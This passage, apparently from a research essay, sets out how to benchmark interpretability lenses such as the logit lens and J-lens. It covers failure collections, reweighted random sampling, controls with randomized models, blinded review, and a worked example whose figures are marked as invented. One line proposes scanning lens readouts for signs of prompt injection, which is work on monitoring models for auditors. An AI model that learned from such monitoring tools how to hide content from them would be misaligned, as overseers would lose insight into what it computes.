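Researchers can write cases from the known limits of each method without running any lens. Petrowitsch and colleagues list such limits for the logit and tuned lenses, and Barez and colleagues list them for the J-lens. But cases written this way can cover only problems someone has already noticed. Bowman and Dahl make a similar point about expert-written tests, which they consider useful for diagnosing particular weaknesses but unsuitable as broad benchmarks.

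*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows three lenses side by side on six prompts, which Gurnee and colleagues say they chose to illustrate the failures of the logit lens and the tuned lens. The prompts illustrate those failures well, but if the J-lens beat the other two on all six, that would be very little evidence that it is better, because none of the prompts was chosen to show how the J-lens fails.

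Disagreements between lenses are easy to collect from any text, but most are worthless unless the search accounts for depth. Gurnee and colleagues found that any two of the three lenses almost never agree on the top token in the noisy first third of the network, so an unrestricted search would return mostly disagreements from those layers. Disagreements between the J-lens and the logit lens are most informative between about 38% and 58% of the way up the network, where intermediate concepts start to appear in the J-lens readout but are mostly absent from the logit lens readout.

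Two lenses can also find similar numbers of cases without finding the same ones. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tests whether a lens can find the right answer inside a model that has answered a question wrongly. Depending on the model, the logit lens found it in 23% to 42% of the failures, and a tuned lens in 33% to 43%. Both lenses found it in only 36% to 59% of the cases where at least one did. The paper therefore calls a case readable only with respect to a named method. A set of failure cases should likewise name the lens that failed on each case.

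User reports can turn up problems that nobody was looking for. *J Lens a failed replication on GPT 2* reports a filler-token problem that was discovered by reading the output of a lens that seemed to be winning. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* describes how Nanda's team noticed Chinese phrases meaning "what does it mean" in J-lens readouts after lines of verse. The team then looked for the phrases elsewhere and found them on crossword clues, tweets and other ambiguous text, but also fairly often in ordinary chat data. This second step matters because people report what is striking, which may not be typical. The original prompt can be kept as an example, but a test needs new prompts of the same kind.

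An automated search can cover far more readouts than a person can. Nanda suggests giving a language model the top ten J-lens tokens from every position and layer, and asking it to look for signs of problems such as prompt injection. The same search could also look for words that seem out of place. It would catch odd false alarms more easily than plausible ones, and finding misses would require other evidence of what the activation contains.

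Unequal search effort can also bias the result. Ten thousand attempts to break the old lens and a hundred to break the new one will make the old lens look worse. Bowman and Dahl suggest competitions that compare how hard it is to find valid failures for each system. For lenses, one could run the same search program against each for an equal number of attempts and count only the failures that reviewers confirm.

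### A collection and a sample

None of these methods shows how often a lens fails. To estimate that, researchers need people to review a random sample from a defined population, such as all token positions in a set of auditing transcripts. A failure collection shows where a lens fails, which helps anyone trying to fix it. It is best to keep the collection and the random sample in separate files, because a failure rate calculated from the collection will be far too high.

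Random sampling is slow when failures are rare, but researchers can review likely failures more heavily and correct for it afterwards. Suppose that two lenses read 10,000 activations and disagree on 500. Reviewers check 250 of the disagreements and 250 of the 9,500 agreements. They conclude that lens A missed something in 100 of the disagreements and 5 of the agreements. Each reviewed disagreement represents 2 activations and each reviewed agreement represents 38, so the estimated number of misses is

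$$100\times 2 + 5\times 38 = 390$$

The estimated misses make up 3.9% of all the activations, whereas the uncorrected rate among reviewed cases is 21%. Nearly half of the estimated misses come from activations on which the lenses agreed, so a review of disagreements alone would not have found them. The estimate for that half is rough, because five misses in 250 are compatible with about 80 to 440 misses in 9,500.

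### What to record about each case

Another researcher should be able to reproduce a case and disagree with it. This is an invented record for a J-lens miss on the Mars prompt:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | name, exact version of the weights, numerical precision |
| Prompt | "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is", without a chat template |
| Position | last token, "is" |
| Layers | 12 to 20 of 36 |
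| Lens | J-lens, fitted on 1,000 passages, first 16 positions skipped |
| Expected content | Mars; accepted words "Mars" and "Martian" |
| Evidence that uses neither lens | an activation copied from a prompt about Neptune's moons makes the model answer "blue" |
| Confidence | confirmed |
| Type of failure | miss, cause unknown |
| How the case was found | random draw from a list of two-step questions |
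| Family | planets |

The evidence field is the most important and the hardest to fill in. In the example, the copied activation comes from a prompt that asks how many moons the eighth planet has. "Blue" answers neither that question nor the original one, so the activation must have carried something about Neptune into a calculation about color. This supports the view that the model works out which planet it is, subject to the usual limits of such interventions. A readout from a third lens with the same decoder would not be independent evidence.

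The entry on how a case was found shows what the case can be used for. A randomly drawn prompt can count towards a failure rate, but one kept because the old lens failed on it can't. Saving the top few hundred tokens of each readout also lets others apply a different cutoff. Ni and Zou's results show how much the cutoff can matter.

### Types of failure

A single failure rate combines problems with different causes and different remedies. The types below cover most of the failures described so far.

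| Type | Counts as | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable basis | miss | The logit lens gives fragments such as "vah" in the middle layers of the Mars prompt. |
| Output crowds out the step | miss | On a protein sequence, the tuned lens gives the next letter of the sequence. |
| No single token | miss | The J-lens shows "black" when the concept is a black hole. |
| Effects that vary with context | miss | In early layers of Gemma-3-4B-it, the J-lens ranks words with many senses low. |
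| Fixed tokens | false alarm | After thresholding, the J-lens on GPT-2 gives only nine different top tokens across 60 prompts. |
| Association | false alarm, if the question is what the model inferred | A model that repeats its peers' wrong answer also shows an intermediate associated with that answer. |
| Step absent from the model | not a lens failure | A model told which answer to state may not work out its own. |
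| Scoring error | not a lens failure | The score tracks the fragment "autom" while the model uses the token "automne". |

The evidence is often not enough to identify the cause of a failure. A blank readout in an early layer, for example, could have several explanations, and "unknown" is then the right entry for the failure type. Assigning a type from the readout alone would be circular, because the type is supposed to explain the readout.

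Results should also be reported separately for each kind of content. With the extended word lists, Donnelly and colleagues' J-lens did well on ordinary user requests but no better than guessing on tasks with hints of a test. The median across their four datasets doesn't show this difference.

### Cases where a lens should find nothing

A lens can improve its score on a set made only of misses by listing more words, so the set also needs negative controls. One example is the prompt about a ripe tomato, which leads to "red" without requiring Mars. The best controls are similar enough to the real cases that a lens could plausibly get them wrong.

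Another kind of control uses a model that has learned nothing. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested methods that highlight the parts of an image behind a classifier's decision (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*). When they replaced the classifier's trained weights with random numbers, some methods still highlighted much the same parts, so those highlights couldn't have depended on anything the classifier had learned.

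*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a similarly surprising result in language models. It compares sparse autoencoders trained on ordinary models with others trained on versions with random weights, including Pythia models before any training. An automated procedure scored the interpretability of 100 features sampled from each autoencoder. The scores for trained and random models were much closer to each other than to those of a control based on random vectors. This is likely because text itself is highly structured, and a random network preserves some of that structure. Graders who rate whether a readout looks coherent could be fooled in the same way.

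*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomizes the interpretability tool instead of the model. Baselines with frozen random components scored about as well as fully trained autoencoders on three measures (0.87 against 0.90, 0.69 against 0.72, and 0.73 against 0.72). A similar test for a J-lens could replace the fitted matrix at each layer with a random matrix of similar size.

There are two useful ways to randomize the model when testing a lens. Randomizing every weight and refitting the lens gives a floor for the hit rate. The other way is to keep the trained input vectors and unembedding and randomize only the layers between them. If the R-lens still shows "Japan" at "sushi" in this model, the association is already in the trained input and output vectors, so the readout is no evidence that early layers compute anything.

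Passing these controls is only weak evidence that a lens works. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a formal test against randomized networks and finds that the test removes some false discoveries for probes and makes the remaining effects considerably smaller. But the paper also calls the test a low bar. A random network lacks nearly everything a trained one has, so a lens could pass and still confuse Mars with Jupiter.

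Partly trained models would be a harder control, because they have learned common words but few facts. The repository *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* has data for 24 stages of training, but full Jacobians only for the final model. Anyone using the earlier stages as controls would have to fit those lenses themselves.

A control also rarely scores exactly zero. *On the Tip of the Tongue* includes a probe trained on shuffled labels, which still flagged 10% to 15% of the failures as readable. A probe trained on the correct labels flagged 27% to 31%, and the meaningful result is the difference between the two probes.

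Finally, the set needs positive controls, which are cases where the content is known to be present. Ni and Zou first tried to read a model's private answer to a multiple-choice question while the model stated a different one. In models that gave in to their peers, the readout ranked the original letter first only about 6% of the time, which could have meant that the models had genuinely changed their answers. But when a coordinator told a model which letter to report, the readout ranked the model's own letter first in 0 of 1,000 cases. The method couldn't detect a difference that was known to exist, so Ni and Zou drew no conclusion from the 6% and redesigned the study.

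### Graded answers and blinded review

Many reference answers are uncertain but still useful, so a yes-or-no label loses information. A simple scale has four grades. "Confirmed" means an experiment that uses neither lens supports the expected content. "Likely" means the model's behavior suggests that content, but nobody has run such an experiment. "Absent" applies to negative controls, and "unresolved" to everything else.

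Bowman and Dahl distinguish careless mistakes and unclear instructions from legitimate disagreement among annotators, such as whether someone who ate a burrito ate a sandwich. They describe two ways to handle examples with legitimate disagreement, which are to discard them or to keep them and record the distribution of annotators' answers. Discarding is simpler, but in a lens benchmark it would probably remove many of the abstract concepts that an auditor cares about. A better plan is to report the main result on confirmed cases, then repeat the analysis with the likely ones included.

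Some cases should stay unresolved. In Ni and Zou's study, Llama-3.1-8B conformed to its peers most of the time. Its J-lens score for the original intermediate was 0.03 when its earlier answer was visible and 0.25 when that answer was hidden. The model may have stopped computing the intermediate in the first condition, or the lens may have missed it. Ni and Zou think a fault in the lens is unlikely, because the same lens found the intermediate in other conditions and refitting the lens changed little. But all of this evidence comes from the J-lens, so recording the case as a miss or as a correct negative would be a guess.

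Human reviewers should write down the expected words and a grade before they see any readouts, using only the prompt, the model's answer and any experiments that don't involve a lens. They should then see the readouts in random order, without the names of the lenses. Blinding will be imperfect, since word fragments often reveal that a list came from the logit lens. Reviewers can guess which lens produced each list, and the results should include how often they guessed correctly.

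At least two people should review each case independently, and simple agreement between them can be misleading. Suppose two reviewers judge whether each of 200 readouts contains a false alarm. Both say yes to 20 and no to 160, and they disagree on the other 20, with each saying yes to ten. They agree 90% of the time. But each says yes to only 15% of the readouts, so two people answering at random at that rate would agree 74.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

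$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{observed}}-p_{\text{chance}}}{1-p_{\text{chance}}} = \frac{0.90-0.745}{1-0.745}\approx 0.61$$

The reviewers agreed on only half of the 40 readouts that at least one of them called a false alarm. A third reviewer can settle the disagreements, provided they don't know which lens produced each readout. If the three still can't agree, the case is unresolved.

### A small benchmark from sampling to verdict

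Suppose researchers want to know whether a new lens misses fewer unspoken intermediate concepts in one open model than an old lens does. All results below are invented.

They start with a large list of two-step questions that the model answers correctly. They group the questions into families by intermediate concept, then randomly draw 100 families whose concept is a name, such as "Mars", and 100 whose concept is an ordinary word, such as "spider". As Ni and Zou did, they assign 30% of the concepts to a development part and seal the rest, so no concept appears in both. This leaves 70 sealed families of each type. They add 200 sealed negative controls per type, each with a different word that should be absent.

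Mistakes should happen in the development part, where the researchers choose the cutoff, the accepted words and a band of layers for each lens, using the same procedure for both. They also run the positive controls and the model with random weights, and they stop if either lens fails. Ni and Zou's work shows why this stage is necessary. Their planned cutoff of 10 selected no layers on their first model, so they changed it to 100 before running any test. They later relaxed a check because a second model would have failed it (0.28 against a required 0.30), and they recorded the change.

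The researchers then publish their plan, along with a digital fingerprint of the sealed files that would reveal any later change. A lens scores a hit if an accepted word is in its top ten at two or more layers of its band. The plan also states the verdict rule, which applies to each type separately:

- The new lens is "better" if it has fewer misses, with a $p$ below 0.05 on the exact McNemar test, and the 95% interval for its increase in false alarms ends below 5 percentage points.
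- It is "worse" if the old lens meets the same conditions against it.
- Otherwise, the researchers "cannot tell".

A verdict of "better" or "worse" must also hold when every unresolved case is counted against the winning lens. Under this rule, a lens that finds more concepts but raises many more false alarms isn't better. A small but consistent lead isn't enough either. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, the J-lens has such a lead, with four wins out of four, but the paper acknowledges that this test alone doesn't establish the difference.

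Reviewers confirm the intermediate concept in 60 families of each type, and leave ten of each type unresolved, before looking at any sealed readouts. Someone outside the team then runs both lenses once.

| Result on the sealed part | Names | Ordinary words |
|---|---|---|
| Misses, old lens | 15 of 60 | 41 of 60 |
| Misses, new lens | 14 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
| Concepts found only by the new lens | 6 | 20 |
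| Concepts found only by the old lens | 5 | 4 |
| $p$ for the difference in misses | 1.0 | 0.002 |
| False alarms, old lens | 4 of 200 | 8 of 200 |
| False alarms, new lens | 7 of 200 | 9 of 200 |
| Increase in false alarms, in points (95% interval) | 1.5 (−0.7 to 3.7) | 0.5 (−2.4 to 3.4) |
| Verdict | cannot tell | better |

For ordinary words, the verdict has to hold however the ten unresolved families are resolved. The lenses gave the same result on eight of them. Of the other two, only the new lens showed the expected word on one, and only the old lens showed it on the other. In the worst case for the new lens, its extra hit was a false alarm and the old lens's was correct. Then $p$ would be 0.004 and the interval for false alarms would end at 4.1 points, so the new lens would still be better.

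For names, the data are compatible with the new lens missing up to about 12 percentage points fewer names than the old one, or up to 9 points more. "Cannot tell" therefore means that either lens could be better. Yet a test on only the 15 names the old lens missed would have favored the new lens, 40% to 0%, and a test on only the 14 names the new lens missed would have favored the old lens, 36% to 0%.

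The plan doesn't include an overall verdict, because the overall result depends on how many cases of each type the researchers chose to include. With equal numbers of each type, the new lens's miss rate is 14 percentage points lower. If nine in ten of the concepts auditors look for were names, the expected reduction would be only about 4 points. Estimating the real proportion requires a random sample of the text auditors read.

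Once someone has seen the results on the sealed prompts, those prompts can only be used for development. The 39 concepts that the new lens missed can go into the failure collection, with their records, for whoever builds the next lens. Testing that lens will require a new sealed part.
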